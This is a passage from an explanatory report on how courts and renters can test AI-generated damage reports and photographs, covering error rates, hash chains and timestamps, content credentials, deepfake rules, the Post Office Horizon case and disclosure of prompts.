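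Error rates may work better than a likelihood ratio. In an experiment with 738 people, *Diagnostic Information Versus Likelihood Ratios* found that participants distinguished strong evidence from weak evidence better when they saw information about performance and errors than when they saw a ratio. This favours a sentence such as "In tests on similar cars, 59 of every 100 flags were right", provided that the company tested similar cars. The report can put the ratio in an appendix for anyone who wants to recalculate.

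Studies of AI chatbots give similarly mixed results. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that percentages can help people decide when to trust a system, and that the effect of verbal hedges depends heavily on their wording. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that hedging made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong, but did not make users more accurate.

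Marking uncertainty in more detail isn't always better either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual pieces of text made people agree with the AI more without helping them find its errors. Marking it on the relations between statements made people check outside sources less, perhaps because they thought the marks made checking unnecessary. A damage report should therefore put the uncertainty, and the photograph the reader should check, next to the finding that decides who pays.

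None of the 17 papers in the review by Morrison and colleagues tested insurance adjusters or staff who handle card disputes. These people see many similar reports, so they might learn what the numbers mean or learn to ignore them. A company could test this by giving its staff past cases with known outcomes and varying only how the report expresses uncertainty.

### Does candour help the other side?

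A rental company might object to stating how certain each finding is, because doing so gives the renter an argument. If the report states that 41 of every 100 similar flags are wrong, the renter will quote that sentence first. Hedges can also make readers less willing to accept correct findings, so the company will probably lose some disputes in which the renter did scratch the car. A competitor that writes "damage occurred during rental" in every report may collect more money.

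But if the 59% figure is enough to defeat the claim, the claim was weak before the company disclosed the figure. Human experts in English criminal cases already have to disclose anything that might undermine the reliability of their opinion, even when it helps the side that didn't hire them. A company that wants people to rely on its scanner as they would on an expert has a poor case for being held to a lower standard.

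Being candid about certainty also lets the company distinguish its strong claims from its weak ones. If every report sounds certain, an adjuster who has seen several turn out wrong has reason to doubt them all. If the reports give tested figures, the adjuster can put more trust in a 93% finding because the company was willing to print 59% on another.

The company can also use these figures to estimate what better evidence would be worth. If the inspector checks all 479 flagged cars and the company bills only when she agrees, it avoids about 175 wrong bills and misses about 28 correct ones. At $400 each, renters are spared about $70,000 in wrong charges, and the company forgoes about $11,400 it was owed. The company may not like that trade, but it would have trouble explaining to a judge why it billed renters without the inspector's check.

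## Making forgery and later changes detectable

An honestly reported error rate doesn't help the renter if somebody drew the scratch onto the return photograph or reworded the report after she complained. A photograph forged from the start and a record altered later need different defences. Fairly simple mathematics can expose almost any change made to a file after a certain moment, but it can't show whether the file was already false by then.

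### How a hash exposes a change

A hash is a short code of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file. A toy version multiplies 7 by 31, adds the length of the scratch in millimetres, and keeps the last three digits. A 40 mm scratch gives 257. If somebody later changes the length to 60 mm, the calculation gives 277, and anyone who wrote down 257 will know that the entry has changed.

The toy example has only 1,000 possible codes, so a forger could easily find another entry that gives 257 (a scratch of 1,040 mm would do). Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte code from a file of any size. Changing one pixel of a photograph gives a completely different code, and these functions are designed so that nobody can in practice find two files with the same code. This protection can fail over time, as it did for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1. A company that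 keeps records for years should therefore hash them again with a newer function before anyone breaks the old one.

A hash mismatch doesn't prove forgery, because messaging apps often compress photographs, which changes the hash even though the picture looks the same. Both sides should keep the original file from the camera, not just the copy they sent.

### Linking the entries in a log

If the company stores each hash next to its report, anyone who can replace the report can replace the hash too. A hash chain makes this harder because each entry includes the hash of the one before. In the toy version, the calculation for each new entry starts from the previous entry's code instead of from 7:

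| Entry | Scratch | Code | Code if somebody changes entry 1 to 60 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 mm | 257 | 277 |
| 2 | 25 mm | 992 | 612 |
| 3 | 55 mm | 807 | 027 |

The change to entry 1 alters every later code, so someone who had kept only the last code, 807, could tell that something before it had changed.

To connect her own report to that last code, however, the renter would need every entry in between. There could be hundreds of thousands, all about other customers. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, gives a much shorter proof. For a log of four reports, A to D, the company builds it in three steps:

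1. Hash each report.
2. Hash the codes for A and B together, and the codes for C and D together.
3. Hash those two results together to get a single code, the root, which depends on all four reports.

Suppose C is the renter's report. The company gives her the code for D and the joint code for A and B. She hashes her own copy of C, combines that hash with D's code, combines the result with the joint code for A and B, and compares the final code with the root. If they match, the log contains her report exactly as she has it. She can check this without seeing anyone else's report.

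She needs two codes for a log of four reports and three for a log of eight, because each doubling of the log adds one code. Starting from one report, 20 doublings give 1,048,576, so 20 codes are enough for a log of a million reports. At 32 bytes each, the 20 codes take up 640 bytes, compared with 32 million bytes for a list of every report's hash.

### When one party controls the whole log

All of this works only if the renter has a code the company can't change. If the company runs the log by itself, it can alter the entry for her report and recompute every later hash in seconds.

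The company can also drop the end of the log. The first 900 entries of a 1,000-entry chain are also a valid chain, so nothing in them would reveal that a later entry is missing, such as an inspector's note that the mark had washed off. Or the company can keep two logs, each of which would pass every check, and show one to the renter and the other to her card issuer.

The remedy is to put a hash somewhere the company can't alter it. One way is a trusted timestamp. The company sends the hash, but not the report, to an outside service, which adds the time and signs the result. If the company rewrites the May 6 report in June, it can't get a May timestamp for the new version. But the company could have prepared two versions on May 6, had both timestamped, and later presented whichever suited it.

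An outside witness makes later changes to the records detectable by publishing the root hash of their Merkle tree each day where everyone can see it. For years, the timestamping company Surety printed a weekly hash in the classified pages of *The New York Times*. Web browsers now rely on public logs, also built as Merkle trees, to help expose certificates that someone obtained for a website they don't own.

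The simplest method is to give the other party a copy immediately:

| What the company does | Timestamp on the log | Outside witness | Copy sent to the renter at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites an old entry | Exposes it | Exposes it | Exposes it, for her own report |
| Drops the end | Exposes it only if someone else kept a later timestamp | Exposes it | Exposes it, for her own report |
| Shows two versions | Doesn't expose it | Exposes it | Exposes it if she and the other reader compare |

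For a $400 dispute, the copy is probably enough. The hire company already emails the renter a report, so it could attach the photographs and the hash of the provenance file, which lists the drafts, settings and edits. If she later obtains the file, she can check that it hasn't changed since the email. The company should send the pickup photographs at pickup, because otherwise it has three days to replace them.

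#### What a timestamp leaves open

A timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain time, but the file may have been created earlier. A timestamp is enough when the photograph only has to prove that damage was present by then. If the renter photographs an old scratch before driving away, a timestamp of 09:15 on May 3 shows that the scratch was there by 09:15. Likewise, an early timestamp on the company's return photograph rules out damage in the company's car park that evening.

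The company's pickup photograph has to prove that the door was still undamaged on May 3. A photograph from April, taken before another customer scratched the door, could carry a valid timestamp from May 3. To rule that out, the company could include something in the picture that nobody could have known earlier, such as a random code the booking system generates at the desk.

### What the law makes of a matching hash

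Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) lets a party use a certificate to authenticate data copied from a device or file, on much the same terms as Rule 902(13). A qualified person certifies that a process of digital identification, usually a hash comparison, shows that the copy matches the original.

An IT employee at the hire company could honestly sign such a certificate for the return photograph. It would establish that the court's copy is identical to the file on the company's server. If somebody had edited that file a week before the employee copied it, the hashes would still match.

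EU law gives more help to a party that used an outside timestamping service. The eIDAS Regulation, which covers electronic signatures and similar services, creates a category of "qualified" timestamps from providers that national authorities supervise. Courts must presume that a qualified timestamp's date and time are accurate and that the data have not changed since. The renter would then need evidence to rebut this. A court can't reject an ordinary timestamp merely because it is electronic or not qualified, but the company would have to prove that it was reliable.

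Vermont's statute creates a comparable presumption for records on a blockchain, a type of hash-linked log that many parties hold at once, but the presumption doesn't extend to the truth of a record's contents. The same limit applies to every method described so far. If the entry "damage occurred during rental" is in an unbroken chain of hashes, the chain proves that the company made that claim on May 6 and hasn't changed it, but the claim may still be wrong.

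### Forged photographs in damage claims

The best-documented dispute over altered damage photographs involves a London academic who rented a flat through Airbnb. The host sent photographs and claimed that the guest had caused more than £12,000 of damage. Airbnb told her to pay £5,314, according to PetaPixel's *Airbnb Host Allegedly Edited Images to Make False Damages Claim Against Guest* (2025). She appealed after noticing that the cracks differed slightly between two pictures of the same coffee table. She also offered a statement from a witness who had been with her at checkout.

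Airbnb apologised, refunded the guest almost £4,300 and began an internal review of how it had handled the case, according to The Guardian's *Airbnb guest says images were altered in false £12,000 damage claim* (2025). She alleges that somebody altered the photographs, possibly with AI. Neither report cites a forensic examination, but the mismatch she found is good evidence, and Airbnb had the same two pictures when it first decided against her.

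She could compare the photographs only because the host had sent two of the same table. A forger can avoid this check by sending a single close-up, so a claims desk should ask for several angles and a wider shot. This will work less well as image tools get better at keeping an object consistent between pictures.

Customers forge photographs too. Schneier on Security's *Using AI-Generated Images to Get Refunds* (2025) points to a report about scammers in China who did this with AI-generated images to get refunds. Insurers worry mostly about this kind of fraud. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) quotes a *Forbes* article in which Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner, collects some of their figures. McLarens, a UK firm that assesses claims, reported a 300% rise in suspected fake documents in the first quarter of 2023. Allianz warned of what Daniel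 calls a "similar threefold jump" in manipulated images, video and documents.

Each company did its own counting, and McLarens counted suspected fakes, not proven ones. As Daniel reports them, neither figure includes the number of claims, so the first, a 300% rise, could be an increase from 5 documents to 20, which is fourfold, not threefold. Some of the increase may have come from staff looking harder. The figures are reasonable evidence that insurers were finding more suspicious material, but they don't measure the share of claims that contain a forged photograph. They also cover only what customers submit, and nobody appears to publish a comparable figure for hosts or hire companies.

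### Photographs signed by the camera

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes large technology companies, publishes a standard for attaching a signed history, called Content Credentials, to a photograph. A camera that supports the standard holds a secret key. When it takes a picture, it hashes the image, adds details such as the device and the time, and signs the bundle. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone then edits the picture in software that supports the standard, the software adds a signed entry that lists the edits.

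If the return photograph had valid credentials, the renter would know that a device with a recognised key had signed it and that any changes since then were listed. That would be strong evidence that nobody had secretly painted a scratch onto the stored photograph. But it would not show that the camera was pointing at her car. As Daniel notes, somebody can photograph an AI-generated picture on a monitor, and the device will record a new, genuine-looking photograph.

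A flaw in the camera's software can also make the signature unreliable. In 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user found a way to make the camera sign an image it had not taken.

Credentials are easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't preserve them, many messaging apps and websites remove them when they process a picture, and somebody with something to hide can strip them out. Usually, though, a photograph without credentials never had any. Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon have joined the C2PA or related projects, but Daniel wrote in February 2026 that the vast majority of photographs submitted as evidence carried no provenance data.

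Daniel prefers to examine the phone or camera that took the picture. A genuine photograph sits among thousands of others, with file names in sequence, consistent dates and a record of which app created it. Forging all of that is much harder than forging one image. Daniel does these examinations for a living, so he has an interest in recommending them, but his reasoning is sound. Nobody will hire an examiner for a $400 dispute, but the renter can still bring her phone to the hearing and show the judge the pictures taken just before and after the disputed one.

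### Can software or people spot a fake?

At its October 2026 meeting, the federal evidence committee heard from a panel on deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio fabricated with AI. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said people can't tell the output of recent models from authentic material. Both have worked on labelling AI media, so they have a professional reason to think courts should look at a file's history instead of relying on detection. But they also know the generators well, and their employers have little to gain from telling judges that fakes are undetectable.

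The published evidence on software mostly supports them. Daniel cites a NIST report and several independent evaluations, which found that no detection method was reliable by itself across different kinds of content and attack. Detectors often do well on laboratory test sets, but their accuracy drops sharply on compressed pictures or on fakes from generators they weren't trained on. General chatbots are a poor substitute for detectors. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, used a free tool to remove the watermarks from 20 videos made with OpenAI's Sora, then showed the videos to three chatbots. Gemini failed to identify 78% of them as AI-generated, ChatGPT 92.5% and Grok 95%. Newer versions of the chatbots may do better.

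Detectors of fake photographs have the same base-rate problem as the damage scanner. If 1% of claim photographs are fake, and a detector flags 90% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine ones, about 85% of the photographs it flags are genuine. Some tools only give a score, such as "86% likely to be fake", without checking whether compression or odd lighting could explain the result. A claims desk can sensibly use such a score to decide which customers to ask for the original file, but not to reject a claim.

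People are no better at telling authentic material from AI-generated material. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, classified 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, they did slightly but significantly worse than chance. They performed at chance on images and audio, too readily accepting fakes, and below chance on video and text, too readily dismissing genuine items. Legal training made no difference, and participants were most confident about the medium they judged worst.

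A result below chance depends partly on which items the researchers chose, and a judge usually has other evidence besides the picture. Still, a 40 mm scratch is much simpler to fake than a face and offers fewer clues. A claims handler's certainty that a photograph "looks real" therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence.

#### The Mendones ruling

Courts have caught some fakes, but the best-known one was crude. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted videos that supposedly showed a witness named Geri Haas. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared two of them with a third that seemed genuine. The speaker in the suspect videos was monotone and nearly expressionless, and her mouth didn't match her words. A photograph from a doorbell camera showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background.

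The judge also considered metadata, which indicated that an iPhone 6 had recorded one of the videos. The plaintiffs' explanation depended on features that required at least an iPhone 15 Pro, according to the court, as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025). At a hearing in June 2025, one plaintiff said that some witnesses shown in the suspect material had died or that she couldn't contact them, according to the legal technology group EDRM.

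TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* reports that Judge Kolakowski dismissed the case as a sanction in September 2025 and refused to reconsider in November. She remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. A small claims judge would have even less time, funding and expertise to examine a photograph of a car door.

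### Draft Rule 901(c)

The federal committee has a rule for such cases in draft. At present, under Rule 901(a), a party offering a photograph needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Draft Rule 901(c) would add a two-step test when the other side alleges that somebody used generative AI to fabricate all or part of an item:

1. The challenger must present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. Merely calling the item a deepfake isn't enough.
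2. If the challenger does so, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

The draft note, printed in Furman's report, warns that testimony from a witness with knowledge will not usually be enough at the second step, because a good fake can fool someone who was there. The rule would also cover evidence that a party authenticates by certificate, including a copy with a matching hash under Rule 902(14).

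The first step addresses what lawyers call the liar's dividend, which is that people can dismiss genuine evidence as fake once everyone knows that fakes exist. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man suing a casino pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in its security footage and alleged deepfake insertions. The casino had to commission a forensic report, the police submitted a declaration, and the judge watched the footage before finding no sign of alteration.

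In *Matter of M.S.* (2026), New York's highest court demanded more from the party offering the evidence. It held, by four votes to three, that nobody had properly authenticated videos used in a family court case, even though the videos accurately showed furniture in the home. The majority reasoned that forgers usually start with pictures of real places and alter only the part they care about. The dissenters feared that anyone could now demand expert proof just by alleging a deepfake.

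The majority's observation is relevant to damage photographs. A forger who starts with a real photograph of the car will get the number plate, wheels and car park right, so those details don't show that the damage is real. But the dissenters have the better general rule, because a $400 claim is too small to justify paying for an expert whenever someone alleges forgery without evidence.

#### Is the rule necessary?

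In January 2026, the Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, surveyed federal judges, and 931 (45%) replied. Only 15 said a party had ever challenged a photograph, video or recording before them as a deepfake, and ten of those had seen it once. Five of the 15 wanted the rules changed, compared with 55% of the judges without such experience who answered the question, though 15 is a very small group. Largely because of the small number of cases, the committee decided in May not to propose the rule yet, but to keep a text ready.

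The survey counts challenges to evidence, so it can miss successful fakes, which may never be challenged. One judge mentioned an informant in Texas whose false audiovisual evidence had led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later dropped the charges without explanation, and the truth came out only when the court sentenced the informant. Brinsa points out that nobody has established that the informant used AI. The survey also left out state courts, card issuers and claims desks, where most forged damage photographs would turn up.

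Some scholars think the existing rules are enough. Riana Pfefferkorn argued this in a 2020 article and still holds the view, according to Starling Lab (2026), a research centre at Stanford. Edward Cheng, an evidence scholar, argues that if convincing fakes become common, jurors will stop trusting pictures and judge the person who presents them. Capra, the committee's reporter, replies that fakes could mislead jurors for a long time before that happens, and that courts would still need to tell genuine videos from false ones.

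For the renter, the draft's main weakness is the first step. She may suspect that somebody added the scratch to the return photograph, but the company's computers hold all the evidence that could support her: the original file, the metadata and the access logs. The study of 1,783 people would let a challenger get past that step with a specific reason for suspicion, which seems fairer when one side holds all the data.

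In September, Capra partly addressed this by proposing a list of facts that could support a challenge, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in custody and the absence of the original file. If the company could produce only a compressed copy, the renter could point to the missing original. The rule would still not cover a scratch that a clerk drew by hand in ordinary editing software, because no generative AI was involved.

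### Parties without certified devices

By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight facts on Capra's list concern what anyone can see or hear in the item, and the rest concern the file's history and other evidence. Brinsa concludes that if a file's contents can't show that it is genuine, the party that holds its history wins. In a dispute over a hire car, the company nearly always holds that history. Its scanner could sign every image and timestamp every log, while the renter has an old phone and a picture she sent to her sister through a messaging app.

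A judge might then believe the company's photograph because it has credentials and doubt hers because it has none. It would be reasonable to believe that the company's file is unaltered, but not to doubt hers for lacking credentials. Suppose that 98% of genuine photographs and all forged ones lack them. A forged photograph is then only 1 / 0.98, or about 1.02, times as likely as a genuine one to lack credentials. This likelihood ratio is so close to 1 that their absence is practically no evidence of forgery.

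The ratio will rise as more devices sign their pictures. If only 20% of genuine photographs lacked credentials, it would be 5. But that average would be wrong for someone whose phone can't sign pictures, because her photographs would lack credentials whether or not they were genuine. People with such phones will tend to be poorer, so a rule that treated a missing signature as suspicious would mostly affect them. It would be better to let credentials count in a photograph's favour and draw no conclusion from their absence, unless the person had a device that signs pictures and can't explain why this one is unsigned.

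Renters can do a lot to protect their evidence without special equipment. Which?'s *How your holiday rental could charge you £500 for damages* advises people staying in holiday lets to take timestamped photographs or videos at check-in and check-out, using an app that adds the time if necessary. A time printed on a picture is weak evidence, because anyone can change a phone's clock or edit the digits. Emailing the picture to the rental company before leaving is better, because the company then holds a copy that it can't plausibly accuse the renter of altering later.

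The company could make this routine by accepting renters' photographs in its app at pickup and sending back a timestamped receipt with the photographs' hashes. This would cost very little and protect both sides equally. If the company later lost its copies, the renter could match her originals to the receipt.

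## How the other party can test the record

A renter who took her own photos of the car door can use them to contradict the damage report. Her position is much weaker if all the evidence is inside the company's systems, as it was for the people who ran Britain's post offices.

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run local post office branches. From 1999, the Post Office had them keep their accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system. When Horizon recorded more cash than a branch had, the Post Office told the sub-postmaster to pay the difference and, in many cases, also prosecuted them. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon (Mayer Brown, 2025). Horizon had not been working properly, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash the convictions.

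### The presumption that computers work

Until 1999, anyone who relied on computer evidence in an English criminal court had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been working properly at the time, and that any faults had not affected the output. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, recounts this history in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Parliament repealed the requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

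Mason (2025) argues in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that the commission wrongly based its advice on breath-alcohol devices. Such a device makes one kind of measurement, and the police can check it against a sample of known strength. Horizon handled the accounts of thousands of branches, and sub-postmasters could see only their own branch's accounts.

A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the other side then has to prove that it worked, according to EWI's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, a notice from an institute for expert witnesses. But the evidence of faults in Horizon was in Fujitsu's records. To get those records, a sub-postmaster had to persuade a court that they were relevant, which was hard to do without evidence of a fault.

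June Tooby, who ran a branch in County Durham using an earlier system called Capture, defended herself and told the judge why she thought the computer was wrong. He dismissed the idea without considering it, according to Lord Beamish, a campaigner for the sub-postmasters, in Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill*.

Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, went on trial in October 2010 over a £74,000 shortfall. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more Horizon data. Shortly before the trial, a Fujitsu engineer wrote a note about a bug that caused errors in branch accounts. The note reached the Post Office's legal department, but nobody gave it to her defence. She went to prison while pregnant, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

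Many of the faults came to light through *Bates v Post Office*, a civil case brought jointly by 555 sub-postmasters. They asked for the Known Error Log, in which Fujitsu's staff recorded problems with Horizon. The Post Office argued that the log was irrelevant and outside its control. A hire company could make a similar argument about its scanner supplier's records. Once the claimants had the log, their expert could look for known bugs that might have caused the shortfalls. In December 2019, the judge found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", that bugs had caused shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could add transactions to a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing.

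The Post Office had agreed days earlier to settle for £57.75 million. After legal and funding costs, about £12 million was left for the claimants, a little over £20,000 each.

The presumption was only one cause of the convictions. The Ministry of Justice has cautioned that changing it would not have prevented the Post Office's deliberate failure to disclose evidence, according to Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight*. That is true, but the presumption also made it easier to benefit from hiding evidence, because the Post Office didn't have to prove that Horizon worked and so lost nothing by keeping quiet about the faults.

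The presumption that the computer was working helps the holder of a model-written record less than it might seem. In the example of the scratched car, 41 of every 100 flags are wrong even when the scanner works as intended. Similarly, a language model that invents a sentence isn't malfunctioning. A renter in an English court can therefore accept that the computer was working and still argue that its finding is unreliable. She needs only the system's ordinary error rate, which is easier to establish than a malfunction on a particular afternoon.

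### Where reform stands

In May 2022, a British minister said the government had "no plans to review the presumption" (Parallel Parliament, *Admissibility of Evidence*, 2022). In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on it in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The ministry wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not material that a device merely records. Such a reform would cover the finding that the scratch is new, but not the return photograph of the door.

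In February 2026, Chakrabarti proposed restoring the old requirement. The minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption could be an "enormous obstacle" for defendants but said that the amendment was too broad. She said it would cover the text messages, medical records and vehicle licensing printouts that criminal courts see every day, and could bring those courts to a standstill. Baroness Kidron, who supported the amendment, had already argued that the law can't treat computer evidence as beyond question precisely because it is so common.

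Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and ministers turned to changing the rules of criminal procedure instead. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked, then approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with interested peers. But the committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not change the part on hearsay, where the draft belonged, so the presumption remained in place. The draft covered only criminal cases, although a peer had asked in March for the civil rules to follow, as Parallel Parliament records.

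Kidron asked in the same debate how a person could dispute a computer's mistake without proper access to the system, and part of the answer is knowing what to ask for.

### What the renter should request

The renter can begin with one email. In it, she should give the rental number, deny causing the scratch, ask the company to keep everything connected with the rental, and request these items:

| Request | What it could reveal |
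|---|---|
| All pickup and return photographs, as original files | Glare, dirt, an old scratch, a different car or signs of editing |
| The scan from the previous renter's return | Whether the scratch was already there |
| The first draft of the report | That the model wrote "may have occurred" |
| Every edit, with its author and time | That a clerk removed the hedge without opening the pickup photographs |
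| The instructions given to the model | That the template always demands a date for the damage |
| The billing threshold | That the company bills at a 5% probability |
| Error rates, including for dirty cars | How often a flag like this one is wrong |
| The number of bills disputed and reversed | How often the company has already backed down |

If the company will send only one of these, the previous renter's return scan is probably the most useful. The same scanner took it, usually under the same lights, so it may show the part of the door that glare hid in the pickup photograph. It could also hurt her case, because if the door was undamaged then, the damage almost certainly happened during her rental or while the car was parked between rentals. She may then do better to argue about the price.

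Both sides could misuse the reversal figures. Suppose the company billed 600 renters last year, 90 of them disputed the bill, and the company reversed 45 of those bills. The company could say that it reversed only 7.5% of its bills, and the renter could say that half of the disputed bills were wrong. The true error rate is probably somewhere in between, because renters who know they caused the damage are less likely to dispute the bill, but some renters pay wrong bills to avoid an argument. The company may also have reversed some correct bills to keep customers happy.

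In a US lawsuit, the renter could turn the list into formal requests, which the company would have to answer or object to. The draft of Rule 707 would also have required the company to give her enough notice to make those requests. In the EU and UK, she can get some of the material without suing. Data protection law entitles her to a copy of her personal data, normally free and within a month, and that data probably includes photographs filed under her booking.

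EU law may also entitle her to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the woman was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data. If the credit company claimed the details were a trade secret, a regulator or court would have to weigh that claim against her rights. The ruling concerned automated decisions, so a hire company might argue that it doesn't apply when a clerk approves each bill.

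### Trade secrets, cost and withdrawn models

The hire company may refuse some requests, claiming that its settings and its supplier's software are trade secrets. A US judge can respond with a protective order, which might let only the renter's lawyer and expert see the material. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered this kind of access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program for analysing mixed DNA samples.

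Source code would tell the renter's expert less about an AI scanner, because the scanner's behaviour depends mostly on numbers it learned in training. The expert would learn more by running the scanner on photographs of doors whose condition is known, which the supplier can allow without revealing how it works. The photographs and edits on the renter's list contain no trade secrets. The company might worry that customers would exploit knowing the smallest scratch it records, but they probably couldn't exploit knowing that it bills at 5%.

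The company has a stronger objection if it argues that the request would cost too much. US federal courts limit discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) to what is proportionate to the case, and a judge is unlikely to order weeks of work over $400. The renter should therefore ask for files that already exist, such as the one-page provenance file, and for totals instead of other customers' records. If the company replies that it would take months to work out its error rate, it has effectively admitted that it billed her without knowing the rate.

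Sometimes the supplier has withdrawn the version of the model that wrote the report. Running the current version on the old photographs is easy, but it tests a different system, which may share the old one's mistakes. Test results for the old version would be better evidence. Without them, a judge can still look at the photographs and give the model's finding little or no extra weight. That is fair to the company, which, unlike the renter, could have negotiated with the supplier to keep old versions available.

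### Privilege and the prompts

The company may also claim that its instructions to the model are privileged. Privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. US courts also protect work product, material that a party or its lawyer prepares for a lawsuit. English law has a similar protection.

A work-product claim would be weak for the damage template, which staff wrote before any dispute and use for every rental. It would be much stronger for a prompt in which the company's lawyer asked a model to find weaknesses in the renter's complaint. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California treated the prompts that the plaintiffs' lawyers had used to test ChatGPT as work product because they reflected the lawyers' thinking.

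A party may want to use a model's answer as evidence but keep the prompt secret. Under Ontario's draft rules, according to Wilbur, a court could require the party offering AI-generated evidence to identify the system, its training data, the inputs and the prompts, and to support the evidence's reliability. The party would not automatically have to reveal the prompts. But if it withheld them, the judge could exclude the evidence, because a prompt can distort the answer so much that nobody can rely on it.

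Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee behind the draft, gives the example of an employer that asks a model to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues. The answer will be materially different if the employer asks for a comparison of the worker's *lack* of productivity instead. That question invites a list of missed deadlines, even for a good worker. Likewise, "Describe the new damage on the left rear door" assumes what the renter disputes. Asking the model to "Report any differences between these photographs" avoids that assumption.

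The draft is a sensible compromise, because a party can protect its strategy as long as it doesn't ask the court to trust the result. Judges would also need to ask about discarded prompts, or a party could try ten prompts and disclose only the most innocent-looking one that gave the answer it wanted. The draft is harsher on hidden AI use, because a court that found undisclosed AI-generated material would presume it inadmissible.

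The committee has sent an amended version to Ontario's attorney general. The province's small claims court has its own rules, so the change may not help someone disputing a $400 bill. Ontario is also considering a narrower general duty of disclosure. Each side would produce the documents it relies on and those it knows the other side would need, rather than every relevant document. The first draft of the damage report should count as a document the renter needs, but if the company disagreed, she might never find out.

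### An expert's prompts at trial

In 2020, an explosion at Watson Grinding, a factory in Houston, killed three people and destroyed about 200 homes. Homeowners sued several companies, including 3M, which they accused of failing to properly service the factory's gas detection system. 3M hired an expert witness, Jason Autenrieth, who used ChatGPT to write significant parts of his report.

Autenrieth's prompts came out during the case. Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, quotes one in which he asked for "an exceptional expert witness report" defending 3M's standard of care. In another, he asked that the report show how 3M was 0% at fault. The plaintiffs' lawyers claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80% of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, and Autenrieth had to answer questions about it at the trial in 2026.

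The prompts matter more than the percentage, because an expert could investigate an accident, reach his own conclusions and still have a model write most of the text. In these prompts, Autenrieth gave ChatGPT the conclusion and asked for a report to support it. That gives a jury good reason to trust the report less, which the finished text alone would not have done. It doesn't prove that 3M was at fault, and Autenrieth may have reached his view before he opened ChatGPT.

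English judges want experts to disclose their use of AI before cross-examination. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Civil Justice Council recommended requiring disclosure when AI produced or informed a significant part of an expert's report. It also describes *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), in which a social worker used Microsoft Copilot to help write assessments of a parent and of relatives who might care for a child. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give that work considerable weight.

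### Lost and withheld evidence

Courts dealt with missing evidence long before computers. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and kept them. The goldsmith didn't produce the stones, so nobody could value them. The judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. Lawyers call this an adverse inference.

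US federal courts are more lenient when electronic data disappear. Suppose the renter complains on May 9, and the company's system automatically deletes the pickup photographs on June 2. Rule 37(e), which also governs deleted drafts, would apply unless someone else, such as the scanner's supplier, has copies. Her complaint gave the company reason to expect a lawsuit, so leaving automatic deletion on would usually count against it. If the loss harmed her case, the judge could bar the company from telling the jury what the photographs showed. The court could presume that the photographs were unfavourable to the company, or decide the whole case against it, only if the company meant to keep them from her.

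That condition is hard to meet. A company that deletes every customer's photographs after 30 days can say it had no particular renter in mind. The drafters adopted the condition in 2015, partly because companies were storing enormous amounts of data to avoid severe penalties for careless losses. They had a good reason, but a careless company now has less to fear than the goldsmith did.

Rule 37(e) covers only lost data. If the company still has the photographs but refuses to hand them over, the renter can ask the judge to order the company to produce them. If the company disobeys, the judge can treat the disputed facts as proven.

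#### The Tesla crash data

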